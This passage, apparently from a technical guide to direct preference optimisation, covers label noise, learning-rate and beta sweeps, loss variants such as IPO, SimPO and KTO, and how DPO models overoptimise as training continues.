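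Even pairs that start on-policy become off-policy as the model changes, which may be why offline DPO did worse than online DPO in the 2025 experiments by Lanchantin's team.

Geng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B on 50,000 prompts. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The pairs written entirely by weaker models had raised the same model's average to 64.5. The prompts differed, so the two DPO results aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that having the model write the chosen answers is better. Using both kinds of pair may be better still, as it was in one of the Apertus 1.5 experiments.

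### Wrong labels

Some labels in any preference dataset will be wrong. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them are flipped at random. At the first step of DPO, every pair has the same weight, so the wrong labels cancel part of the gradient from the right ones. On average, this leaves a fraction $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of the gradient that fully correct labels would give, which is 60% when 20% of the labels are wrong and zero when half are.

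Wrong labels can gain influence later in training. DPO gives the most weight to pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. Once the model has learned the general pattern, many of those pairs will be mislabelled, and further training may make the model memorise them.

DPO seems to tolerate a fair number of doubtful labels. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, its labels matched the original ones, which were based on model size, in 80.5% of cases. DPO averaged 63.4 with the original labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's, so changing about a fifth of them made little difference. But many of the disputed pairs were probably close calls, so the experiment shows less about the effect of clearly wrong labels.

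Reversing every label is a harsher test. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the weaker model's answers to its own lowered its average score by 0.7 points. Lee and colleagues got a more puzzling result in mathematics, where even preferring wrong answers to right ones improved the model. They trained Nemotron-8B on Nemotron-4B's answers to 3,500 problems, using all four combinations of right and wrong answers as the preferred and rejected responses. The starting model scored about 71.1%. Preferring right answers to wrong ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and preferring one wrong answer to another gave the worst, 71.9%. Preferring wrong answers to right ones gave a score between the two.

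Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. This could explain the gains from pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. It explains the gains from the reversed pairs less well, because the reasoning behind a wrong answer is probably worse on average. Part of these small gains may come from some general effect of the training or from chance variation between runs.

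Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because they push the model in a consistent direction. The Chatbot Arena votes weren't random mistakes, and 34,269 of them cut the safety score by a third. It is therefore worth checking before training whether the chosen answers consistently differ from the rejected ones in some way unrelated to quality.

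## Choosing the learning rate, beta and loss variant

A DPO run needs a learning rate, a beta, a batch size and a number of epochs (passes over the preference pairs). The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. The batch size is the number of pairs used for each update, so for a given dataset, the batch size and the number of epochs determine how many updates the model gets.

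Most groups train with the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradients so that each update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. The learning rate is therefore a fairly direct limit on how far the weights can move. For Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues used a peak rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ (5e-7) and about 6,000 updates. They raised the rate to its peak over the first 10% of the run and then lowered it linearly, so the average was about half the peak. A weight that moved in the same direction in every update would have changed by about 0.0015 in total.

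Beta controls how quickly the loss stops pushing on a pair as the model learns to separate the two answers. The gradient weight on a pair starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once the margin reaches 2.9, which requires the two answers' log-probability ratios to differ by 29 when beta is 0.1 and by 294 when beta is 0.01. At the smaller value, the loss barely slows training, so how far the model moves depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of updates.

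A learning rate that is too low is easy to spot because the scores stay at their SFT level. A rate that is too high, or a beta that is too small, is harder to spot because chat scores may keep rising. The damage appears in tests of reasoning, coding or instruction following, or in answers that suddenly become much shorter.

### How DPO came to use low learning rates

In *Tülu 3*, a blog post about the model of that name, Lambert writes that the first influential DPO models, in autumn 2023, all depended on finding a better, lower learning rate. Zephyr's peak learning rate for SFT was 2e-5, 40 times its DPO rate of 5e-7. Rafailov and colleagues' default for DPO was 1e-6, only twice Zephyr's DPO rate, so developers who started from their usual fine-tuning rates had to lower them much more than those who started from the paper's default.

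One likely reason for the small steps is that DPO, unlike SFT, has no natural stopping point.

Zephyr's settings also worked on a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2. In *RLHF progress*, on Interconnects, Lambert describes copying them directly and getting a strong model on the first run. Tülu 2's model card on Hugging Face lists a learning rate of 5e-7, batches of 32 pairs and three passes over the data. *Camels in a Changing Climate* gives beta as 0.1, the same as Zephyr's.

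When Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO the following year, they tried three learning rates and three betas. They kept the learning rate at 5e-7 and the three passes over the data, but lowered beta to 0.01. Their runs therefore had a much weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model than Zephyr or Tülu 2 had. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the best beta depends on both the model and the data, which makes it hard to call either value the standard one.

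The right number of DPO passes also depends on how long SFT ran. After one DPO pass, Zephyr already ranked almost every training pair correctly, which would normally be a sign of overfitting. Yet Tunstall and colleagues got their best chat scores with three passes, provided that SFT had lasted only one. When they ran SFT for longer, extra DPO made the model worse.

### A sweep on an 8-billion-parameter model

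The Apertus 1.5 report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), includes an unusually detailed set of sweeps. The team ran most of the offline sweeps on the SFT checkpoint of Apertus 1.0 8B. For the standard DPO loss, they tested every combination of four learning rates from 5e-8 to 1e-6, five betas from 0.01 to 1, and batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512, in 60 runs.

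The best run used a learning rate of 5e-7, a beta of 0.05 and a batch size of 512, and raised the average score on 16 tests from 47.8 to 51.9. The next nine runs scored within half a point of it. Nine of the top ten used a learning rate of 5e-7 or 1e-6, and none of the ten used a beta of 0.5 or more.

Models with such similar averages can still be quite different. The table compares two of the top ten runs, which had the same learning rate and batch size. MBPP consists of short Python problems.

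| Test | SFT | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 5.1 | 32.5 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| MATH | 15.2 | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| BBH | 54.1 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 60.1 | 63.2 | 56.7 |
| Multi-IF | 59.7 | 58.7 | 50.8 |
| MBPP | 36.0 | 38.2 | 34.2 |
| Average, 16 tests | 47.8 | 51.8 | 51.7 |

The smaller beta gave better chat and mathematics scores, but it made the model worse than the SFT checkpoint on instruction following, MBPP and BBH's reasoning tasks. A developer looking only at the average would see no reason to prefer either setting, and one looking only at AlpacaEval would choose a beta of 0.01.

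Xu and colleagues conclude that batch size matters little, which seems right for the average score. With beta at 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7, the average fell only from 51.8 to 51.5 as the batch shrank from 512 to 128. But the score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements, fell from 66.5 to 57.0, compared with 78.5 for the SFT model. Smaller batches mean more updates in each pass, so the model can drift further from the SFT model if the learning rate isn't reduced too.

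### Length-normalised DPO

The standard loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so long answers tend to have larger log-ratios than short ones. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \rho(y_c) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \rho(y_r)\right)\right]$$

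Beta now multiplies an average per token instead of a sum, so it has to be much larger to have the same effect. For a 300-token answer, the usual range of 5 to 10 is equivalent to $5/300$ to $10/300$, or about 0.017 to 0.033, on the sum. This lies between the values used for Zephyr and by Ivison and colleagues. The equivalent value depends on length, so for a 100-token answer, a beta of 5 equals 0.05 on the sum.

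Part of DPO's derivation does not hold for this variant. If the reward is the per-token average, the normalising term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is also divided by each answer's length, so it cancels only when both answers are equally long.

Xu and colleagues swept beta and the learning rate for this loss on the same checkpoint, with a batch size of 128. The table shows how much the 16-test average changed from the SFT model's 47.8.

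| Learning rate | Beta 0.5 | Beta 2.5 | Beta 5 | Beta 25 | Beta 50 | Beta 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-8 | +0.2 | 0.0 | No gain | 0.0 | Not tried | Not tried |
| 1e-7 | +1.6 | +3.2 | +4.1 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| 5e-7 | No gain | No gain | +2.5 | +5.1 | +3.8 | +2.5 |
| 1e-6 | No gain | No gain | No gain | +5.5 | +4.4 | +3.2 |

The learning rate and beta need to be tuned together. At a learning rate of 1e-7 the best beta was 5, but at 1e-6 a beta of 5 gave no improvement and the best was 25. This is what one would expect if beta restrains how far training moves the model, since larger steps need more restraint. A sweep of the learning rate alone, with beta fixed at 5, would have made 1e-6 look too high for DPO.

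Training went too far in the run with beta at 5 and a learning rate of 5e-7. Its AlpacaEval score of 44.1 was the highest in the sweep, and its average was still 2.5 points above the SFT model's, but BBH fell from 54.1 to 32.5 and MBPP from 36.0 to 29.8.

The best beta, 25, is well above the usual range, but for a 300-token answer it is equivalent to a beta of about 0.083 (25/300) applied to the summed log-probabilities. That is close to the 0.05 and 0.1 that did best with the standard loss, so the two sweeps agree better than they appear to.

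The length-normalised run's average score was 1.4 points higher than the best standard run's. The gain came mainly from ToxiGen, instruction following and HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages. The normalised run kept or improved more of what the SFT model could already do, but it was worse at chat, scoring 30.2 on AlpacaEval against the standard run's 37.7. The standard loss might have matched its average with a different combination of settings, but none of the 60 standard runs did.

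The team then reused the chosen settings for Apertus 1.5 without a new search. As a check, they multiplied the learning rate by five on an intermediate 8B checkpoint, and the averages changed by at most 0.1 points. With beta at 25, results were evidently similar across a wide range of learning rates.

### Online settings and the move to 70 billion parameters

Xu and colleagues tested online DPO at three learning rates, with beta kept at the standard 0.1 and 256 prompts per step. Online DPO gained 4.4 points over the SFT model at 5e-6, 3.3 at 1e-6 and 3.2 at 1e-5. Offline DPO from the same checkpoint gained 3.7. When the online stage followed an offline one, 5e-6 was again the best rate, with a total gain of 5.4.

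These rates are five to ten times those that worked best in the standard offline sweep, but the final online run had only 948 updates. A bug in the online DPO sweep also made the program sample answers from the initial model instead of the current one, so the runs used to select the rate weren't online. The team fixed the bug but kept the rate.

The 8B settings failed on the larger model. The team compared these settings with a lower learning rate and a higher beta, starting from Apertus 1.0 70B. The table gives averages for groups of tests.

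| Measure | SFT | Rate 5e-6, beta 0.1 | Rate 2e-6, beta 0.25 | Rate 2e-6, beta 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60.5 | 44.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 29.3 |
| Instruction following | 68.9 | 79.7 | 76.8 | 75.7 |
| Chat | 6.4 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| All tests | 46.3 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| Answer length in tokens | 280 | 160 | 246 | 253 |

The 8B settings gave the best chat and instruction-following scores and raised the overall average, but they also shortened answers by more than 40% and lowered the coding score by 16 points. The gentler settings avoided both problems. The team changed the learning rate and beta together, so the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

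The final 70B run went back to a beta of 0.1, with a learning rate of 2.5e-6 and 512 prompts per batch. Its learning rate and number of updates were both half those of the 8B run, so its weights could move only about a quarter as far. The 70B run also started from a model that had already been trained with offline DPO.

The choice between offline and online pairs also interacts with these settings. On the 8B model, about three quarters of the 0.9-point lead of mixed pairs over online pairs came from three of the 33 development tests. One was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the other two were AIME sets, on each of which the model trained on mixed pairs solved two more problems. This may be why the lead disappeared in a repeat of the comparison on the final SFT checkpoints.

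At 70 billion parameters, applying offline DPO after reinforcement learning raised the chat score from 19.5 to 39.5, while online DPO reached only 24.2. But offline DPO lowered instruction following by four points and left the share of broken outputs at 10.6%, while online DPO cut it to 2.2%. These different strengths could explain why the team used both in sequence for the larger model.

### IPO, SimPO and KTO

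Researchers have also proposed dozens of changes to the loss itself. Three of the best known are Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).

IPO replaces the sigmoid with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \rho(y_c) - \log \rho(y_r) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The IPO loss is smallest when the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses differ by exactly $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when beta is 0.1. Because pushing them further apart raises the loss, we would expect IPO to resist overoptimisation.

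SimPO drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. It also asks for a minimum margin, $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Without a reference model, nothing in the loss ties the model to its starting point.

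KTO does not need pairs. It learns from single answers, each labelled good or bad:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y\,(1 - v(x,y))\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(\beta(\log \rho(y) - z)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \sigma\big(\beta(z - \log \rho(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model, which serves as a baseline, and $\lambda_y$ sets how much good and bad answers count. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. It suits data in which users rate one answer at a time, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

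### A controlled comparison of the variants

Papers that propose a new loss usually test it on their own choice of model and data, which makes the results hard to compare. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li's study from March 2026, compares many methods with the same code, data and optimiser settings. Its roughly 240 runs all start from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models. The preference pairs come from the models' own answers to the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, while SFT used the dataset's solutions.

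The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. The GRPO row shows the best of three versions of that method.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | Not tested | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

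At 1.5 billion parameters, one version of GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, beat DPO by nearly nine points, but the other two versions scored only 39.6% and 5.2%. SFT also beat every preference method at that size. SimPO was the worst preference method at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion.

The reversal at 7 billion parameters depends on the grading rule. The scores in the table count an answer only if it follows a prescribed format. A more lenient rule that takes the final number wherever it appears gives DPO 85.0%, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5%, SimPO 81.0% and SFT 80.3%, which puts DPO first and SimPO barely ahead of SFT. The paper attributes the reversal largely to formatting, so its advice to prefer SimPO at this size seems too strong.

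Format affects the scores even more at 3 billion parameters. The starting model scores 10.7% under the strict rule but 62.9% under the lenient one. In the original runs, SFT, DPO and SimPO all reduced the lenient score to between 40% and 45%. So the apparent gains from SFT and DPO at that size came from better formatting, while the models got fewer final numbers right.

SimPO's poor results on the smaller models may reflect its settings more than its loss. Li set beta to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, although SimPO's beta multiplies a per-token average log-probability. To reach the required margin, the averages for the chosen and rejected answers would have to differ by 5, making the chosen answer's tokens about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's. The gradient weight is still 0.5 at that point, so the loss does little to limit further updates. In the Apertus sweep, length-normalised DPO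 also failed with a beta of 0.5 at the same learning rate of 1e-6.

A separate part of the study compares plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs of each. DPO averaged 49.8%. Two variants scored about four points higher: ORPO, which combines a preference term with ordinary SFT, and DPOP, which penalises the model for making chosen answers less likely. Neither lead was statistically significant after correcting for testing 19 variants. The only significant difference was for SimPO, which scored 11.5 points lower than DPO.

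The study found no variant that significantly beat DPO, but its results don't rule out gains of several points. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and with five runs each, a variant that varied as much would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the corrected significance threshold. Li puts the effect of the loss at about one point, but even IPO, KTO and DPO, which all use a reference model, differed by more than three points at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

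### How much results vary between runs

Some of these differences come from the random seed. After fixing the bug that had made supposedly different runs identical, Li repeated the five main SFT and preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 points for IPO, 0.6 for SFT and DPO, and 1.8 for KTO and SimPO. The original DPO score, 51.2%, was higher than all three new ones, which ranged from 48.2% to 49.6%. SimPO's original score, 43.4%, was also above its new range of 36.9% to 41.1%.

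At 3 billion parameters, DPO was run with only two seeds, and the results were 16.5% and 12.4%. Differences of two or three points between single runs are therefore weak evidence, though many comparisons of losses rely on them.

In the larger comparison of variants, 12 of the 20 methods each had the same final loss in all five runs, yet test scores varied between runs for all 20. Identical training should have produced identical models, so it isn't clear what caused the variation that the significance tests rely on.

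The 7-billion-parameter results are in effect single runs, because Li did not repeat them after fixing the bug. They also used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes trained all the weights. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li compared LoRA with full training at 3 billion parameters and found little difference. But SimPO scored exactly 6.90% with each, which would be an unusual coincidence, and the check can't show what full training would do at 7 billion.

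All the training data came from grade-school mathematics, and the differences between methods hardly carried over to other tests. On MATH, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters, including GRPO, scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. On three tests of general reasoning, no method changed the average by more than 0.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters or 0.6 points at 7 billion. The study provides little evidence about chat or instruction following, where developers use DPO most.

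Even so, its advice to begin with plain DPO is reasonable, and in his book Lambert likewise considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. The Apertus sweeps suggest that a developer with a limited number of runs should use them to tune the learning rate and beta together, scoring each skill separately.

### Published settings

The table lists settings from the projects discussed here. Batch sizes ranged from 8 in Li's study to 512 in the online run for Apertus 70B, so the same learning rate can change the model by quite different amounts.

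| Loss | Model | Parameters | Learning rate | Beta | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, offline | Qwen 2.5, Li's study | 0.5B to 7B | 1e-6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Standard, offline | Zephyr | 7B | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Standard, offline | Tülu 2, comparison with PPO | 13B | 5e-7 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Standard, offline | Tülu 2 | 70B | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Length-normalised, offline | Apertus 1.5 | 70B | 1e-6 | 25 | 1 |
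| Standard, online | Apertus 1.5 | 8B | 5e-6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Standard, online after offline | Apertus 1.5 | 70B | 2.5e-6 | 0.1 | 1 |

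## Overoptimisation and when to stop training

Training for longer on the same preference pairs can make a DPO model's answers worse even while the loss keeps falling. Researchers first measured this kind of overoptimisation carefully in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the large model's score for the answers first rose and then fell.

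DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. It still fits an implicit reward to a limited number of preference pairs. The trained model is that reward in another form, so errors in the reward directly affect its answers.

### Win rates that rise and then fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration). The three methods apply different losses to the same margin $m$ between the two answers' implicit rewards.

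| Method | Loss on a pair | Effect as the margin grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(m)$ | Keeps pushing, ever more weakly |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | Pushes back once $m$ passes 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-m)$ | Stops pushing once $m$ reaches 1 |

The team trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of beta for each method and size. After SFT, each model made one pass over 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with a learning rate of 5e-7. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset.

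For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Runs with small betas often did best after only a quarter of the training pass, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. That quarter is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates, and the learning rate had reached its full value only 30 updates earlier. The team saved few checkpoints per run, so the true peaks could be somewhat earlier or later.

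With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop in one run could be noise. The evidence is convincing mainly because the pattern recurred across methods and model sizes. It also appeared with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogue data, using a different model, Gemma 2 2B.

The smallest Pythia model moved furthest from its reference at a given beta, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The largest model performed better and declined less. IPO generally kept models closer to the reference than the other methods did, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

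SLiC declined much as DPO did, although its loss stops widening the margin on a pair once the margin reaches 1. DPO's continued widening of the margin on pairs it has already learned therefore can't fully explain the decline. Length, one of the features that models exploit, can't fully explain it either, because correcting for length didn't remove the decline.

### A formula for the peak

Gao and colleagues had found a formula for the rise and fall under reinforcement learning, and Rafailov and colleagues fitted it to their win rates:

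$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the data. The peak is where the slope, $a - b\log d - b$, is zero, which gives $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, for example, the gain peaks at about 0.27 when $d \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of about 7.4. If $R$ measures win rate, that is a gain of 27 percentage points. The gain falls back to zero when $\log d = a/b$, at a KL divergence of about 55.

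With any positive constants, the formula implies that the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so a developer doesn't need to find it exactly if the formula is roughly right. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence loses about 5% of the maximum gain, and stopping at twice the peak's KL divergence loses about 8%.

The data show more clearly that scores rise and then fall than that they follow this formula. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. Gao and colleagues also say that the formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. It isn't much help in planning a run either, because estimating $a$ and $b$ requires test scores from several checkpoints, which may already show the peak.

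### Larger and newer models

Rafailov and colleagues didn't have the computing power to study larger models, but more recent work suggests that overoptimisation isn't limited to small or old ones. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters for several passes over UltraFeedback. They report that, for every base model they tried, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose during the first few passes and then dropped sharply.

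Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar pattern while developing Olmo 3. Performance improved up to a point that depended on the task, then fell with further training. They therefore tuned the number of preference pairs along with the learning rate, which in effect set when training stopped. The final settings for the 7-billion-parameter models were 150,000 pairs at a learning rate of 8e-8 for Think and 260,000 pairs at 1e-6 for Instruct. The 32-billion-parameter Think model used 200,000 pairs at 7e-8. The Think models' rates may be much lower because those models were already good after SFT and had more performance to lose.

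The best stopping point varies widely between projects. Zephyr did best after three passes over the data, or about 6,000 updates, more than 30 times as many as the loosely constrained Pythia runs took to peak at the same maximum learning rate. The projects used different models, data and optimisers, so the best number of updates in one is a poor guide for another.

### Why the loss allows it

The usual explanation for overoptimisation in RLHF is that the reward model scores some unfamiliar answers too highly. DPO doesn't sample new answers during training, so Rafailov and colleagues instead attribute its overoptimisation to the loss, which involves only the answers in the dataset and does not determine what happens to all the others.

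The preference data leaves out almost everything the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token summaries, but the dataset has only 92,000 pairs. If some preferences in the data conflict, many different policies can have the same minimum loss, including some that give a lot of probability to answers nobody has judged.

Xu, Fu and colleagues made this point for a single pair, using an example with three possible answers. In Rafailov and colleagues' version, one judge prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the reference model gives A and B the same probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probabilities. The loss is therefore the same if the trained model gives each of them 50% or if it gives each 5% and a third answer 90%.

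Rafailov and colleagues illustrated the effect with a toy experiment in which a small network made three choices in a row, with three options each time. They first trained it to imitate three sequences, then trained it on one preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a large share of the probability could move to a few sequences outside the pair, with beta at 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy and different results, as one would expect if the loss has many equally good solutions.

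The paper's appendix also suggests why a small beta makes the problem worse. In the optimal policy, the value of a partial answer depends on every token that could come next:

$$V = \beta \log \sum_{v} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\, e^{\,q(v)/\beta}$$

where $q(v)$ is the value of continuing with token $v$. With a large beta, $V$ is close to the average of these values under the reference model. With a small beta, it is close to the highest of them.

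Suppose every continuation has a true value of 0, but the model wrongly assigns a value of 1 to one unseen token, which has a 1% probability under the reference model. With beta at 1, $V$ is 0.02, so the error hardly matters. $V$ rises to 0.54 with beta at 0.1 and to 0.95 with beta at 0.01, where almost the whole error passes back to the tokens leading up to the misvalued one.

These arguments show that the loss permits bad solutions, but not that training will reach them. A language model can't adjust the probability of each answer separately, because the same weights produce all of them. These shared weights let DPO improve answers to new prompts, and presumably also determine which unseen answers gain probability. The theory doesn't explain why quality improves before it declines, so the evidence for overoptimisation comes mainly from the experiments.

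### Signals that mislead

Developers can't use the training loss to decide when to stop. In the Pythia experiments with DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate. Under IPO, ranking accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. The relation disappeared among models of the same size.

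Loss on held-out pairs is not a reliable guide to when to stop training. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at the lowest held-out loss selected a worse checkpoint than the one with the best win rate, and that higher losses often went with better answers. This may be because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A pair with a margin of −3 has a loss of 3.05, compared with 0.69 at the start of training, so a few such pairs can raise the average while most others improve.

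Win rates measure the answers themselves, but they can mislead a developer who relies on one judge. The clearest example is the extended PPO run by Ivison and colleagues, which used their 70-billion-parameter reward model. AlpacaEval 2 kept rising after IFEval and GSM8K had begun to fall, while MMLU hardly changed. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have kept the last checkpoint or trained for longer.

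The likely reason is that GPT-4 both supplied the reward model's training preferences and judged AlpacaEval. Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect. The lowest penalty tested gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score, but performance on GSM8K dropped significantly. Similarly, in the Apertus team's DPO sweep, lowering beta to 0.01 improved AlpacaEval but made instruction following worse than before DPO.

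This also affects how to read the DPO curves. Rafailov et al. and Barla et al. both used a language model to judge quality, so skills that the judge didn't test could have started to decline before the win rate did.

### Stopping early, raising beta or changing the loss

Early stopping can still work if the developer saves checkpoints and tests them. Barla and colleagues argue that it isn't an option because nobody can monitor the quality of generated answers during training. That objection applies to stopping based on the loss, but their own timings suggest that developers could use test scores instead. One pass of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours, while generating and judging answers to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts took about half an hour.

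Some checkpoints should come from the first pass through the data, since performance can peak that early. Some tests should have answers that a program can check. Different skills may peak at different times, as they did in Ivison and colleagues' PPO run, so the final choice of checkpoint will often be a compromise.

A larger beta keeps the model closer to its reference. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. The large reward model's score depended on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty did not improve the score at the same distance. If the same is true of DPO, raising beta makes a long run safer without improving the best result it can reach. Beta is also not a hard limit in DPO because, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution.

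*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts the strength of the KL penalty instead of keeping it constant. The paper describes curves that rise and then fall as common among methods of this kind. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with betas from 0.01 to 0.5, its adaptive method reached a higher peak than ordinary DPO.

A beta that prevents overoptimisation on one dataset may not be the best choice on another. Mahadik and colleagues repeated part of their sweep with UltraFeedback instead of the Olmo project's preference data, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The best settings were the same on both datasets for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The best beta differed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and both the best beta and the best learning rate differed for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

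IPO looks promising in the Pythia experiments, but the comparison held beta constant, and the same beta doesn't keep models equally close to the reference model under different losses. IPO's models stayed closer, which may explain some of their advantage. DPO with a larger beta might have done as well. In Li's comparison on grade-school mathematics, IPO's answers weren't significantly better than DPO's.

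Another approach is to change how much each preference pair counts. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) multiply the loss by a ratio that accounts for the reference model's distribution over answers. They aim to counter the drift away from the reference model that offline training allows.

### Methods with guarantees

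Unlike DPO, whose guarantee requires the data to cover every possible policy, methods that provably avoid overoptimisation need good coverage only of the policy they are trying to match, $\pi^*$. For a single prompt, the measure of coverage is

$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. Suppose three answers make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the data. If $\pi^*$ always gives the first answer, $C^*$ is 2. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst policy, which always gives the third, and for which the same sum is 100.

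Two methods from 2024 already had guarantees based on $C^*$. Chi-squared preference optimisation replaces DPO's usual regularisation with a stricter kind, and DPO+SFT adds an imitation term. But the first method's guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, and the second's assumes access to a known policy that resembles whatever wrote them. Neither assumption holds for UltraFeedback, because many models wrote its answers, including GPT-4, whose probabilities aren't public.

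Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a method that doesn't need this information. It splits the pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains a small LoRA adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate an answer, it combines the resulting models pessimistically. It takes the lowest probability that any of them gives to each possible next token, then rescales these values to add up to 1.

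Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. Taking the lower value for each token gives 50%, 10% and 10%, which become 71%, 14% and 14% after rescaling. The third token's 40% in the second model has little effect because the first model gives it only 10%. An unseen answer that gains probability by accident in one model is therefore less likely to appear.

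The proof covers a setting with a finite list of prompts and answers, $|\mathcal{X}|$ prompts and $|\mathcal{A}|$ answers, in which the policy can treat each one separately. With $N$ pairs, PEPO's shortfall from $\pi^*$ on the RLHF objective is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\, e^{R_{\max}}\, |\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

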